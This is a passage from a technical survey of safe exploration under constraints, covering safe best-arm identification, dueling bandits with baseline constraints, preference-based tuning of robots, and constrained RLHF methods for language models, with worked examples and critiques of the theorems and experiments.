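In the second model of Wang and colleagues, toxicity rises with the dose at a rate of at most 1, and the effect never falls as the dose increases. The Lipschitz rule with L = 1 therefore gives the next safe dose. Ruling out a drug is harder than before, because its effect might jump between the highest dose tried and the highest safe dose. Only a measurement at or above the highest safe dose gives an upper bound on the drug's effect at safe doses.

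The algorithm for this case, SafeBAI-Monotonic, may therefore use doses with a toxicity of up to τ + s, where s is a small allowance that the user chooses. The theorem's guarantee that the algorithm only pulls safe arms counts doses within this allowance as safe. Part of the bound on the number of queries grows with 1/s², so halving the allowance can quadruple that part. A clinic with a strict limit could lower the threshold by s, but this has the same drawback as correcting for the tolerance ε.

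In simulations with 3 to 20 drugs, SafeBAI-Monotonic needed about half as many queries as SafeOpt. Neither used an unsafe dose, and both always found the best drug. SafeOpt has no stopping rule for this task, so Wang and colleagues added one. The simulated response curves also poorly imitate a real trial. The formula gives a toxicity of 0.5 at a dose of zero, above the limit of 0.3, so all safe doses are negative. This makes sense only if the numbers are logarithms of doses.

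### What safety adds to the number of queries

*Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner use any arm at reduced strength, like a fraction of a dose, and gives it one strength at which every arm is safe. The algorithm begins with forced exploration at that strength. It then calculates the highest strength it can certify as safe for each arm, and runs LinGapE, a standard best-arm algorithm, on the arms at those strengths.

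They tested it on four arms with three features. The most informative arm had a cost of 1 and the limit was 0.5, so the learner could safely use this arm only at half strength. Averaged over 10 runs, the results were:

| Algorithm | Queries | Unsafe queries |
|---|---|---|
| LinGapE without safety | 1,915 | 93.5% |
| Safe version | 4,254 | 0% |

An arm at half strength gives a quarter of the information, which is enough to explain an increase of this size. The theory also requires a forced phase to return an arm within ε of the best, and the length of this phase grows roughly with 1/ε². Shang and colleagues describe the phase as an added requirement of safety, but they have no lower bound to show that every safe method needs it. They also found that updating the certified strengths during the second phase can shorten the run.

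Lindner and colleagues compared safe and unsafe search more directly. They spaced ten arms evenly between 0 and 1. Each arm's reward and cost both equaled its position, and the cost threshold was 0.25. MaxRew-F, an always-safe rule, queries the certified arm with the highest reward. Since it had no seed, it picked random arms until it could certify one, so even this rule may begin with unsafe queries. G-ACOL and MaxRew-U may query arms above the threshold. G-ACOL needed the fewest queries, and MaxRew-F was particularly inefficient.

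A calculation shows why. Let the arms be at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The only unknown is the weight φ, and a query at x gives information about it in proportion to x². The learner has to show that the arm at 0.2 is feasible and the one at 0.3 is not. With a seed at 0.1, intervals of the same confidence level and estimates that equal the true values, the numbers of queries compare as follows:

| Rule | Arms queried | Relative number of queries |
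|---|---|---|
| Only the most informative arm | 1 | 1 |
| G-ACOL | From 1 down to 0.3 | About 10 |
| Always safe | 0.1, then 0.2 | About 58 |

G-ACOL loses much of the possible advantage because it stops querying each arm after classifying it. Even so, the safe rule needs about six times as many queries as G-ACOL.

The reported difference between G-ACOL and MaxRew-U is harder to explain. With a single positive feature, the undecided arm with the highest reward is also the most uncertain, so the two rules should always choose the same arm. The difference must come from a detail missing from the description, perhaps the interval widths or an extra feature for the threshold.

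Lindner and colleagues could not run the always-safe rule in their other environments because it got stuck. In the problems with irrelevant features, for example, the rule can certify an arm that shares no features with the important ones, then query that arm forever without learning anything about the boundary.

### Allowing small violations

Some methods need no seed set because they allow a limited amount of violation. They add up the excess over the threshold in every round and count safe rounds as zero, so a round below the threshold can't offset one above it, whereas it could under a limit on average cost.

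DOSS (Gangrade et al., 2024) takes this approach when the safe region is a polytope defined by several unknown linear constraints. It is optimistic about safety as well as reward. It allows an action if at least one set of weights in the confidence set would make it safe, whereas Safe-LUCB requires the action to be safe under all of them. If the action turns out to be unsafe, the answers shrink the confidence set and rule out similar actions later.

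Finding DOSS's next action is NP-hard in general. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (Gangrade and Saligrama, 2025) replaces the search with random draws. Its method, COLTS, adds a random vector to the estimated reward weights, subtracts the same vector from the estimated weights of every constraint, and solves the resulting linear program. The shared vector gives each draw a constant chance of making the true best action look both feasible and at least as rewarding as it is. One version, R-COLTS, makes several draws per round, in a number that grows with ln T, and uses the solution with the highest value.

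Another version, S-COLTS, starts from a known safe action and, with high probability, never violates the constraint. Let Γ be the safety gap of that action and D the difference between its reward and that of the best safe action. If a proposed action could exceed the limit by u, S-COLTS moves it a fraction u/(u + Γ) of the way back towards the safe action, which is just enough to remove the excess. This reduces the reward by roughly D·u/Γ. The set of actions must be convex so that every point between two actions is also available. A manufacturer with a fixed list of recipes may not meet this requirement, since there may be no recipe between two on the list.

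Gangrade and Saligrama give these bounds for T rounds, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

| Method | What the learner must know | Lost reward | Total violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cautious methods | A safe action with gap Γ | (1 + D/Γ)·d√T | 0 |
| S-COLTS | A safe action with gap Γ | (1 + D/Γ)·√(d³T) | 0 |
| DOSS | That some action is feasible | d√T | d√T |
| R-COLTS | That some action is feasible | √(d³T) | √(d³T) |

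The factor 1 + D/Γ is smaller when the seed, the known safe action, has a larger gap Γ. With D = 1, the factor is 3 for a gap of 0.5 and 21 for a gap of 0.05. The bound becomes useless as the gap approaches zero, because a learner whose only known safe action is on the boundary has no room to experiment.

On every problem, the larger of total lost reward and total violations must grow at least as fast as √T, so a method with no violations must lose at least that much reward. If the set of available actions is a polytope, DOSS's lost reward grows only with the square of ln T, while its violations still grow like √T.

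### Which bargain to accept

If the total violation grows like √T, the average per round shrinks like 1/√T. A total of 1,000 over a million rounds, for example, is an average of 0.001. That is acceptable for a bakery testing recipes on customers, since a day with 5.5% complaints instead of 5% does little damage, but not when serious harm begins at the threshold. Under this bound, a thousand excesses of 0.001 count the same as one excess of 1, but the one large excess might kill a patient. Large excesses are also likely to come early, when the learner knows least.

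The length of the experiment also matters, because the bound offers patients hardly any protection in a short trial. With five features and 564 rounds, as many as in the spinal cord trial, d√T is about 119, or 0.21 per round on a scale where costs lie between −1 and 1. Constants and logarithmic factors make the bound larger still.

Strict safety makes sense when a violation would do irreversible harm and there is good evidence that the seed has a comfortable safety gap. Even then, the guarantee holds for the whole run only with probability 1 − δ. If a hospital ran many trials at δ = 0.05, up to one in twenty could include an unsafe dose. The hospital may therefore want a much smaller δ for safety than for choosing the best drug, and Shang and colleagues let the user set the two values separately.

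A simulator or an expert's judgement can supply the seed set for a strict method, but only if it is accurate enough to establish that those first doses are safe.

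## Safety requirements when only comparisons are observed

Safe exploration so far has relied on numerical measurements. In a dueling bandit, the learner shows a person two arms in each round and observes only which one the person prefers. For example, a music service can offer two songs and record which one the listener plays. Regret is usually the gap between the utility of the best arm and the average utility of the two arms shown. It is zero only when the learner shows the best arm twice, but the learner gains no information from that comparison because either copy is equally likely to be chosen.

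The learner can ask a person which of two arms they prefer or which is safer. The answers can differ. For example, a patient may prefer the stronger of two doses because it relieves more pain, even though it is more toxic. Neither answer shows whether an arm's cost is below the safety threshold unless other information fixes the absolute level of the costs.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

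A company that replaces a working recommendation system can always fall back on what the old system would have shown. Deb and colleagues use this baseline to limit how badly a dueling learner may serve people while it learns. In each round, the learner receives K arms, one of which is the baseline's choice. The score of arm x is its probability of beating x*, the best arm available in that round:

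s(x) = σ(θᵀx − θᵀx*).

The best arm has a score of ½, and an arm whose utility is 0.2 lower has a score of 0.45. After every round, the learner must satisfy

total score of the better arm shown ≥ (1 − α) · total score of the baseline,

where both totals run over all rounds so far. With α = 0.05, the better arm in each pair may score 5% less than the baseline on average. Scores depend only on differences in utility, so a learner can enforce this rule with comparisons alone.

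The rule protects quality relative to the baseline but does not guarantee that a separate safety constraint is met. If all K arms are toxic, the most popular of them still has a score of ½. The rule also ignores the worse arm in each pair and lets good rounds offset bad ones. Asking people which arm is safer would not fix this, because the safer arm in each pair would stay close to the baseline while the other could be the most dangerous arm available. Deb and colleagues leave open a stricter version in which the standard applies to every pair rather than to the running total.

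### Why the usual safety test can fail

Conservative algorithms, such as CLUCB (2017), already exist for bandits with numerical rewards. CLUCB adds up the lowest rewards that its confidence set allows for the arms it has explored, then adds the known baseline rewards from the rounds in which it played the baseline. It explores further only if the total is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned.

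Deb and colleagues show that this test can fail when the confidence set comes from comparisons. In their example, every arm has the features (1, u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1, and its utility is 0.5 + gu. With α = 0.05, g is 0.2375. In each round, the learner chooses from two arms, and the baseline always picks the worse one. Every pair is therefore at least as good as the baseline, so the learner does not need to be cautious.

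CLUCB's test can't detect this, because the first feature is constant and comparisons give no information about its weight. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, it also contains weights that give the first feature no value and every arm a utility of at most 0.2375. The baseline's true utility is at least 0.5 per round, and the test requires 95% of that, or at least 0.475. The test therefore credits each round of exploration with at most half the required utility, and the learner has to make up the difference by playing the baseline in at least 47.5% of all rounds, however long it runs. With high probability, regret then grows linearly, by at least about 0.0017 per round.

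The failure persists even if the learner knows the baseline's utilities exactly, but only because the test doesn't use that knowledge to narrow the confidence set. The learner could write an arm's utility as the baseline's utility plus a difference:

θᵀx = θᵀx_b + θᵀ(x − x_b), where x_b is the baseline arm.

The unknown weight cancels in the difference, and a test built on this formula avoids the problem in the example. Deb and colleagues therefore present the result as a limitation of using CLUCB's test unchanged, not as proof that conservative learning is impossible with comparisons.

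### How MaxInP-BC works

For linear utilities, Deb and colleagues propose an algorithm called MaxInP-BC. It extends MaxInP, an algorithm without a baseline constraint that shows the most uncertain pair among the arms that could still be best. MaxInP-BC takes these steps in each round:

1. Fit a logistic regression to all earlier comparisons and form a confidence set with radius β around the estimated weights.
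2. Call an arm promising if no other available arm is certainly better.
3. Find the two promising arms whose difference in utility is most uncertain. These are the candidate pair. Let w be the width √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is the difference between their features and V is the regularised design matrix.
4. Calculate the certificate c = 2βw. If c exceeds B, the largest possible difference in utility, use B instead.
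5. Show the candidate pair if the safety budget can pay for it. Otherwise, show the baseline together with the promising arm whose utility relative to the baseline is most uncertain.
6. Record the answer and update the budget.

The certificate means no promising arm is worse than the best arm by more than c. If the confidence set is correct, the best arm is always among the promising arms. The estimates can then place a promising arm at most βw below the best arm, and they can be wrong by at most another βw.

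To use the certificate in the baseline rule, the algorithm converts it into a score. An arm within c of the best has a score of at least σ(−c), which is at least ½ − c/4 because the logistic function never has a slope above ¼. Showing the candidate pair therefore changes the safety budget by

½ − c/4 − (1 − α)·s_b,

where s_b is the baseline's score. Falling back adds α·s_b, because any pair that contains the baseline scores at least s_b. The budget starts at zero and may never become negative.

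Suppose α = 0.05 and s_b = 0.45. The rule then requires a score of 0.4275 per round, and each fallback adds 0.0225 to the budget. Three rounds might go as follows:

| Budget before | Certificate c | Certified score of candidate pair | Change if shown | Pair shown | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0400 | 0.50 | 0.375 | −0.0525 | Baseline and partner | 0.0625 |
| 0.0625 | 0.48 | 0.380 | −0.0475 | Candidate pair | 0.0150 |
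| 0.0150 | 0.20 | 0.450 | +0.0225 | Candidate pair | 0.0375 |

In the first row, showing the candidate pair would leave a budget of −0.0125, so the algorithm uses the fallback instead. This adds enough to the budget to allow exploration in the next round. Once c is below 0.29, candidate pairs also add to the budget.

The early rounds require more fallbacks per candidate pair. If B = 2 and the learner has almost no information, c is 2 and the certified score is zero. If c stayed at 2, the learner would need 19 fallbacks before it could try a single candidate pair. Using σ(−c) instead of the straight-line bound ½ − c/4 would reduce this to 14.

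### Learning during a fallback

Because the rule counts only the better arm, MaxInP-BC can fall back by pairing the baseline with an arm chosen to make the comparison informative. By the triangle inequality, this comparison is at least half as uncertain as the rejected pair, so repeated fallbacks reduce the uncertainty that caused them. A conservative learner could also show the baseline twice, but the result would be random, and the learner would learn nothing from it when it is most uncertain.

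This leads to the main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the baseline rule holds after every round, and the number of fallbacks stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds T. Up to logarithmic factors, regret is at most on the order of

d√T/κ + D·d²/(κ²α²s²),

where κ is again the smallest slope of the link function, D is the largest gap in utility between the baseline and the best arm, and s is the baseline's lowest score. The second term is the price of caution, and halving α quadruples it.

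Although this term doesn't grow with T, it can be very large. The limit on fallbacks is of order d²/(κ²α²s²). With ten features, B = 2, α = 0.05 and a baseline score of 0.45, that comes to about 18 million before logarithmic factors. A run of 10,000 rounds could therefore use the fallback in every round and stay within the limit. Deb and colleagues say that the performance lost to safety is negligible over long horizons, but with these values the theorem supports that only for horizons far longer than those in most applications.

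The basic algorithm also needs to know the baseline's score, which is the chance that the baseline beats the best available arm. A learner that doesn't know the best arm would rarely know this score, but upper and lower bounds on it are enough. The algorithm uses the upper bound when it tests a candidate pair and the lower bound when it credits a fallback. The upper bound can always be ½, but the learner still needs evidence that the baseline's score never falls below some positive number.

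### Experiments with a baseline

Deb and colleagues simulated 50 problems with ten features and 50 arms per round, for 10,000 rounds each. The baseline was a good arm, and only 14% of the others scored higher. They measured the safety ratio, the total score of the better arm shown each round divided by the baseline's total. With α = 0.05, this ratio must stay at or above 0.95.

MaxInP, which does not apply the rule, had the lowest regret. Its average safety ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds, because the most uncertain pair can consist of two poor arms. MaxInP-BC's average ratio never fell below 0.991, and its regret was 1.39 times MaxInP's. Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the regret of MaxInP-BC.

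These results don't test the theorem, because Deb and colleagues used much narrower confidence sets than the proof requires. They multiplied β by 0.05 for MaxInP-BC and by 0.02 for MaxInP, values they chose through a search on separate problems. For MaxInP-BC, that search kept only settings that satisfied the rule. They acknowledge that tuned settings fall outside the theory and that the safety they report is empirical. The ratios are also averages over 50 runs, so a single run could have broken the rule even if the average did not.

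A second algorithm, BTIGW-BC, handles nonlinear utilities. It can't certify each pair separately, so it bounds the total regret of all its choices and explores only when its accumulated credits cover a quarter of that bound. In a simulation with α = 0.02, the unconstrained version's average safety ratio started at 0.862 and stayed below the required 0.98 for about 190 rounds. BTIGW-BC's ratio stayed at or above 1.014, but its regret was 2.69 times as high. With α at 0.05 or more, or with only ten arms, BTIGW-BC matched or beat the unconstrained version.

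### Dueling with a limited budget

Another kind of constraint limits a resource that every arm uses up, such as money or energy. In a bandit with knapsacks, the learner has a fixed supply for the whole run and tries to earn as much as possible from it. In an earlier paper, *Think Before You Duel* (2024), Deb, Saha and Banerjee study this problem when the learner observes only comparisons. They report that it is harder than with numerical feedback and that, without further assumptions on the budget, it is not learnable in terms of regret, meaning that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

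An invented example shows one way this can happen. Arm A earns 3 per round and uses one unit of the resource, while arm B earns 1 and uses half a unit. A pair's reward and use are the averages of its two arms. With 100 rounds and 50 units, the learner can show A for 50 rounds and earn 150, or show B for 100 rounds and earn 100. If both arms earned 3 more per round, A would earn 300 and B 400. People's comparisons would be the same in both cases, so the learner can't tell which arm to use the units on. However it divides them, in one of the two cases it earns on average at least 33 less than the best choice would, and that gap doubles if the rounds and units both double.

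The impossibility result depends on its assumption about the budget. With 100 units for the same 100 rounds, the resource would never run out and A would be the better choice in both cases, so the learner would only have to find out which arm people prefer. The result therefore doesn't rule out algorithms that assume a suitable budget. It also concerns the total use of a resource, so it doesn't settle whether a learner can enforce a limit on each individual arm.

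### Comparing quality while measuring safety

A learner can avoid much of this difficulty by using comparisons only for quality and measuring safety numerically. One variant of StageOpt, an algorithm that expands a set of arms certified as safe before it looks for high rewards, works this way. After each trial, the learner observes whether the current arm did better than the previous one, along with a number for each safety constraint. Sui and colleagues keep the safety measurements numerical to preserve the safety guarantee, which covers both stages because the second stage also chooses only from the certified set.

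The guarantee of finding a nearly optimal arm doesn't carry over. Its proof assumes numerical rewards and a search rule called GP-UCB, which chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. The variant is therefore provably safe under StageOpt's usual assumptions, but has no proof that it finds the best safe arm. (The printed pseudocode also swaps the conditions for the two stages, so code that follows it would optimise first and expand later. It would still choose only certified arms.)

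Sui and colleagues tested the variant in simulations with one safety constraint, where it did at least as well as SafeOpt, and in the spinal cord trial, where it tried no unsafe electrode pattern. For each pattern, the researchers searched exhaustively through a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes.

*Constrained Preferential Bayesian Optimization and Its Application in Banner Ad Design* (Iwai, Kumagae and colleagues, 2025) also separates taste from measurement. It reports no positive correlation between professional designers' preferences and how often people clicked on the ads. In its system, a designer compares two versions of a banner, and a separate model predicts the click-through rate of each. The predicted rate has to reach a minimum, so in the terms used here, the constraint value is the negative of that rate.

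The system chooses the pair with the highest value of

(expected utility of the better design) × (probability that both designs are feasible).

This rule trades feasibility against quality, so it can choose a pair that may well be infeasible. Suppose one pair has an expected utility of 2 and a 60% chance of being feasible, and another has an expected utility of 1 and a 95% chance. The products are 1.2 and 0.95, so the system shows the riskier pair. If every utility were 3 higher, the products would be 3.0 and 3.8, and the system would show the safer one. Both utility scales fit the same comparisons equally well, so the choice depends on the statistical model's arbitrary zero point.

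Iwai and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 50 comparisons per run. In the banner task, about 90% of the designs it showed were feasible, but only after they had trained its model of the constraint on 1,000 random designs. Without this training, the method did no better than simple alternatives. They also asked 11 professional designers to recolour two banners, making 50 choices for each. Nine designers answered favourably on two of the four questions about the system, and seven did so on the other two. The study relied on opinions and predicted clicks because measuring real clicks would have taken too much time and money.

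The method does not guarantee feasibility. In this application it easily could, at least for the predicted rate, because each prediction takes about 0.3 milliseconds and the system could check every design before showing it. The weighting makes more sense when a check is slow, as with a physical simulation of a building. Iwai and colleagues describe their method as the first to add inequality constraints to preferential Bayesian optimisation, but a variant of StageOpt had already combined comparisons with safety constraints in 2018.

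### When people also report danger

Sometimes a person's judgement is also the only evidence about safety. Cosner and colleagues used an algorithm called Safety-Aware LineCoSpar to tune four controller settings that determine how cautiously their four-legged robot walks between obstacles. In each iteration, the robot tried three combinations of settings. A person then compared how well they worked and labelled each one safe or unsafe.

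Both kinds of answer update a single estimate of utility, with a cut-off between safe and unsafe. The algorithm chooses the next combinations from those it has already tried and those on a random line through the best one so far. It excludes any whose estimated utility is less than half a standard deviation above the cut-off. If the estimate has a normal distribution, a combination that barely passes has about a 69% chance of being safe, which is far below the confidence that safe exploration requires.

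Cosner and colleagues accept this because they regard an unsafe label as undesirable but not catastrophic. In 50 simulated runs on an artificial problem, the exclusion rule reduced the number of unsafe actions with little effect on accuracy. They then tuned the robot for 30 iterations in simulation, seven in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass. It learned to pass between the obstacles, with minor safety violations during tuning.

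The controller has its own safety theorem, which guarantees a limit on how far the robot can stray from the safe region if two of the settings are large enough. But settings based on the worst-case constants in the proof made the robot too cautious to reach its goal. One of them was 0.485, and the learning algorithm could set it to at most 0.05. By that estimate, no combination the algorithm could try met the theorem's condition, so neither the learning method nor the controller guaranteed safety in these tests.

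A simpler approach is to treat every failure as having lost a comparison. Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026), in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, let a person compare two experiments and report whether either crashed. A crash can be any unwanted behaviour from which the system can recover, including a result the person dislikes. Their method, CrashPBO, records each crashed setting as worse than every successful one, and adds the person's comparison only if both experiments succeeded. The first comparison must include at least one success so that there is something to rank crashes against.

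Pairing each of 20 successes with each of five crashes produces 100 artificial comparisons from 25 reports. The statistical model treats these comparisons as separate evidence, so it counts each crash 20 times. This makes the method much less likely to try similar settings again. The repeated counting also magnifies mistakes, because a good setting that crashes once through bad luck loses 20 comparisons.

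On artificial test functions, CrashPBO had 63% fewer crashes and needed less data than the same approach without crash reports. Menn and colleagues also used it to tune a quadcopter's backflips, the swing-up of a pendulum and the remote control of a balancing robot. They state that the method doesn't guarantee safety. Its model ranks settings without estimating how likely a new one is to crash, so it can't show that a setting is safe before someone tries it.

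## Policies and language models

A manufacturer needs only one recipe, but a language model has to answer a different prompt each time. The learner therefore chooses a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. ACOL lists arms and rules them out one at a time, but there are too many policies to do this. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a single prompt has about 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The learner instead changes the model's parameters in small steps.

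The constraint usually changes too. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, first write down a strict version, in which no response the policy can produce may exceed the threshold. They then set it aside as too hard to solve with neural networks. A language model normally gives every response at least a tiny probability, so one harmful response would be enough to break the strict rule. Like most work in this area, they limit the expected cost instead:

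average of c(y) over prompts and responses ≤ τ,

where c(y) is the cost of response y to its prompt and τ is usually 0.

### The multiplier

Training that pursues a learned reward alone tends to degrade a model's responses. Researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from a reference model π₀, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. If the penalty has weight β and the cost has multiplier λ, the best policy gives response y a probability proportional to

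π₀(y)·exp((r(y) − λc(y))/β),

where r(y) is the reward. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, show that the average cost of this policy never rises as λ increases. A learner can therefore find the right λ by binary search, provided that some policy has an average cost strictly below the threshold.

In the earlier three-arm example, arms A and C tied at λ = 4 without the penalty, so λ alone could not determine the mixture. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, λ = 4 gives A and C 42% each and B 16%, for an average cost of exactly 0.5.

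### Safe RLHF

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses with high predicted reward. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), people judge separately which response is more helpful and which is more harmful, and a separate model learns from each kind of judgement. They also label each response safe or unsafe.

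The labels give the cost model its zero, which comparisons can't supply. If people judge y more harmful than y′, the cost model's training maximises

ln σ(c(y) − c(y′)) + ln σ(s·c(y)) + ln σ(s′·c(y′)),

where s and s′ are 1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Reinforcement learning then trains the language model on r − λc. The algorithm raises λ while the average cost is above the threshold and lowers it when the average is below. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training shifted the whole distribution of Alpaca-7B's costs downwards, as measured by a cost model, on prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers.

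Only part of this process is active learning. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds. As training progressed, the model learned to handle most of the safety-related prompts, so from the second round on, people searched for new prompts that would still make it fail. This directs human effort to the model's weaknesses, but unlike ACOL's design, it doesn't calculate which question would be most informative. Within a round, the comparisons and labels are a fixed dataset, and the cost model replaces people during reinforcement learning.

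### A test before release

Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test. They reserve some prompts, train on the others and let the finished model answer the reserved ones. If the cost model gives these m answers a certain average and standard deviation, the test calculates

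average + t·(standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ. If this bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. Training uses a stricter limit than the test, so that the model is likely to pass.

The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model with an average cost above τ is at most δ. Among the models that pass, though, the share that are unsafe can be higher than δ. If training produced only unsafe models, for example, few would pass, but all of those would be unsafe. The proof assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is roughly true with many prompts, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the reserved ones.

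A more serious weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues trained the cost model on comparisons alone, leaving out the terms that Safe RLHF uses to separate safe from unsafe responses. Nothing in their data sets the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, although zero is their main threshold. The test can therefore certify that the average score is below zero without showing that the answers are safe on average. Training the cost model on safety labels as well would fix this without changing the test.

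In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. If the trials were independent, a method that failed 10% of the time would have no failures in about 4% of such experiments. But since the test rejected none of the candidates, the result mostly reflects the cautious training. In single runs at five thresholds, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. When GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts for harmlessness, it preferred the new method's answer 46% of the time and Safe RLHF's 29%.

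### Training without separate reward and cost models

Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model itself. Du and colleagues train only two of these, because they build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a reward model. The formula for the best policy implies that β·ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) equals the reward of y minus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. This term cancels in a comparison of two responses, so the language model's probabilities can replace the reward.

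Du and colleagues first use DPO to train a model π_r on helpfulness alone. The same formula, rearranged, then gives the difference in cost between two responses:

c(y) − c(y′) = (β/λ)·[ln(π_r(y)/π(y)) − ln(π_r(y′)/π(y′))].

They fit the final policy π so that these differences predict people's harmfulness comparisons. If people judge y more harmful than y′, training lowers the probability of y relative to that of y′, compared with π_r.

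The comparisons come from a fixed dataset, but the multiplier λ depends on new queries. In each of K rounds, the algorithm draws responses from the current policy and asks people several times whether each response is safe. It converts the share of "unsafe" answers to a cost by inverting the logistic function, averages the costs and adjusts λ. A second version also collects new comparisons and favours responses that the existing data cover poorly.

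With probability at least 1 − δ, the lost reward and the excess over the cost limit shrink towards zero as the numbers of rounds, labels and comparisons grow. The returned policy is drawn at random from the policies of the K rounds, and the guarantee also covers its average cost over that draw. Du and colleagues assume that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, that some policy is strictly safe and that they know an upper limit on how large λ must be. The first version also needs a dataset that covers the relevant responses well.

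Both bounds depend on the number of possible prompt-response pairs. They show that the method converges in principle, but with 10⁴⁵⁰ possible responses to each prompt, they give no useful number for a real language model.

The experiments don't include the human queries either. Du and colleagues fixed λ at a value from 1 to 4 or adjusted it with an existing cost model. They trained on the dataset from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which has safety labels and separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, their models had a better combination of reward and cost scores than all the other models. On the dataset's test prompts, they did worse than the model trained with Safe RLHF, which needs much more memory.

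### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies a setting where the learner can't ask anything new and has only a fixed set of response pairs that two groups of people have both compared. The policy should serve one group as well as possible while keeping the other group's average reward above a minimum. In the terms used here, the cost is the negative of the second group's reward. The same mathematics applies if the two sources of feedback are judgements of helpfulness and safety instead of two groups.

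They estimate both rewards from the comparisons, along with a bound ε₂ on the error in the constrained reward. Their cautious algorithm tightens the threshold by ε₂ and finds λ by repeatedly halving an interval. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy it returns fully meets the original threshold. This caution reduces the reward by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for N comparisons. If no policy clearly meets the tightened threshold, the algorithm returns nothing.

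This guarantee is stronger than one that only shows the violation shrinks, but it has demanding assumptions. Both rewards must be linear in known features, and the comparisons must cover every direction of those features. The learner must know how often each prompt occurs and be able to calculate exact averages over all responses, which Latham and Moharrami concede is a substantial assumption for open-ended text.

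The threshold also has to be on the right scale, because comparisons again don't determine the absolute level of the safety scores. This level can even differ between prompts, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. As with single arms, setting the limit relative to a reference, in this case the reference policy, avoids the problem.

The experiment used the PKU-SafeRLHF data but reversed the usual roles, so the policy maximised safety while keeping helpfulness above a minimum. The policy only chose between two existing responses to each prompt. The average shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.24 under the reference policy to 0.0006 on the training prompts and to zero on the test prompts. These figures come from learned scores. The researchers also used a different step-size rule from the one in their theorem.

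### Keeping every trained policy feasible

All these methods may produce unsafe policies before they reach a safe one. That matters if people have to read the responses of the intermediate models, or if a company releases one of them. Chen and colleagues therefore define a stricter problem, SafeX-RLHF, in which every policy the learner runs must meet every constraint, including the slightly altered policies it tries only to learn how to adjust its policy.

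As with safe exploration of single arms, the learner needs a safe starting point. Chen and colleagues assume that it knows a policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least ν > 0, and suggest using a model already fine-tuned on good examples. The margin is the threshold minus the policy's average cost, so a feasible policy again satisfies the constraints only on average, and evaluators may still read harmful responses during training.

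Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, adjusts d parameters to maximise

average reward + γ·(ln m₁ + … + ln m_k),

where m₁ to m_k are the margins on k constraints and γ is a small positive number. The logarithm is the same kind of barrier as in the robot that learns from directional corrections. Suppose there is one constraint, and moving one unit in some direction adds 1 to the reward but takes 1 from the margin. With γ = 0.05, the barrier pushes back with strength 0.05/m. That is only 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, but it balances the reward at 0.05 and is twice as strong at 0.025.

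The learner sees neither rewards nor margins, so it estimates everything from people's answers. Each update has these steps:

1. Generate responses with the current policy and ask several people whether each one is safe. Convert the shares of "safe" answers to margins, average them and subtract an allowance for error.
2. For many of these responses, change the parameters slightly in a random direction and generate a second response. Ask people which of the two is more helpful and which is more harmless.
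3. Multiply each estimated difference by the direction of its change and average the results. This shows how the reward and each margin respond to the parameters.
4. Combine these slopes into the slope of the barrier objective, using the cautious margins from step 1.
5. Move in that direction, but take a step so short that no margin can fall by more than half.

Both responses in a pair use the same random numbers, so they are identical until the two policies choose different tokens. Without shared random numbers, chance differences in wording would outweigh the effect of a tiny parameter change. Each pair also gets its own random direction. Earlier methods used one direction for all pairs, which gives the right slope on average over many updates but can be badly wrong for a single update, and one bad update is enough to leave the safe region.

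If the policy class is rich enough, ZO-LBPG comes within ε of the best feasible reward, up to constant and logarithmic factors. With high probability, every policy it runs is feasible. Besides the safe start, the proof requires that costs change smoothly with the parameters, that the learner knows how smoothly, and that near the boundary some direction always increases all the small margins at once.

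### How many answers this takes

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of human queries is at most on the order of

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷.

The first term counts the safety labels. The algorithm makes on the order of ε⁻² updates, with ε⁻⁴ responses per update and ε⁻² labels per response. It needs this many labels because the barrier divides by the margin, which may shrink in proportion to ε. When the margin is small, a small error in it has a large effect, so the learner must estimate it to within about ε². The second term counts the comparisons, with d³ε⁻³ pairs per update and d²ε⁻² answers per pair.

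Halving ε multiplies the first term by 2⁸ = 256 and the second by 128. With single arms and a fixed tolerance, halving ε only quadruples the number of queries.

Chen and colleagues describe the leading term as independent of the number of parameters, but that term dominates only when ε is very small. Ignoring constants, the second term is larger until ε falls below 1/d⁵, which is 1/32,768 for eight parameters. The constants also grow exponentially with the number of constraints. With three constraints, one factor in the first term is at least 10³⁰. The theorem therefore shows that safe training is possible under its assumptions, but it can't be used to estimate how many evaluators to hire.

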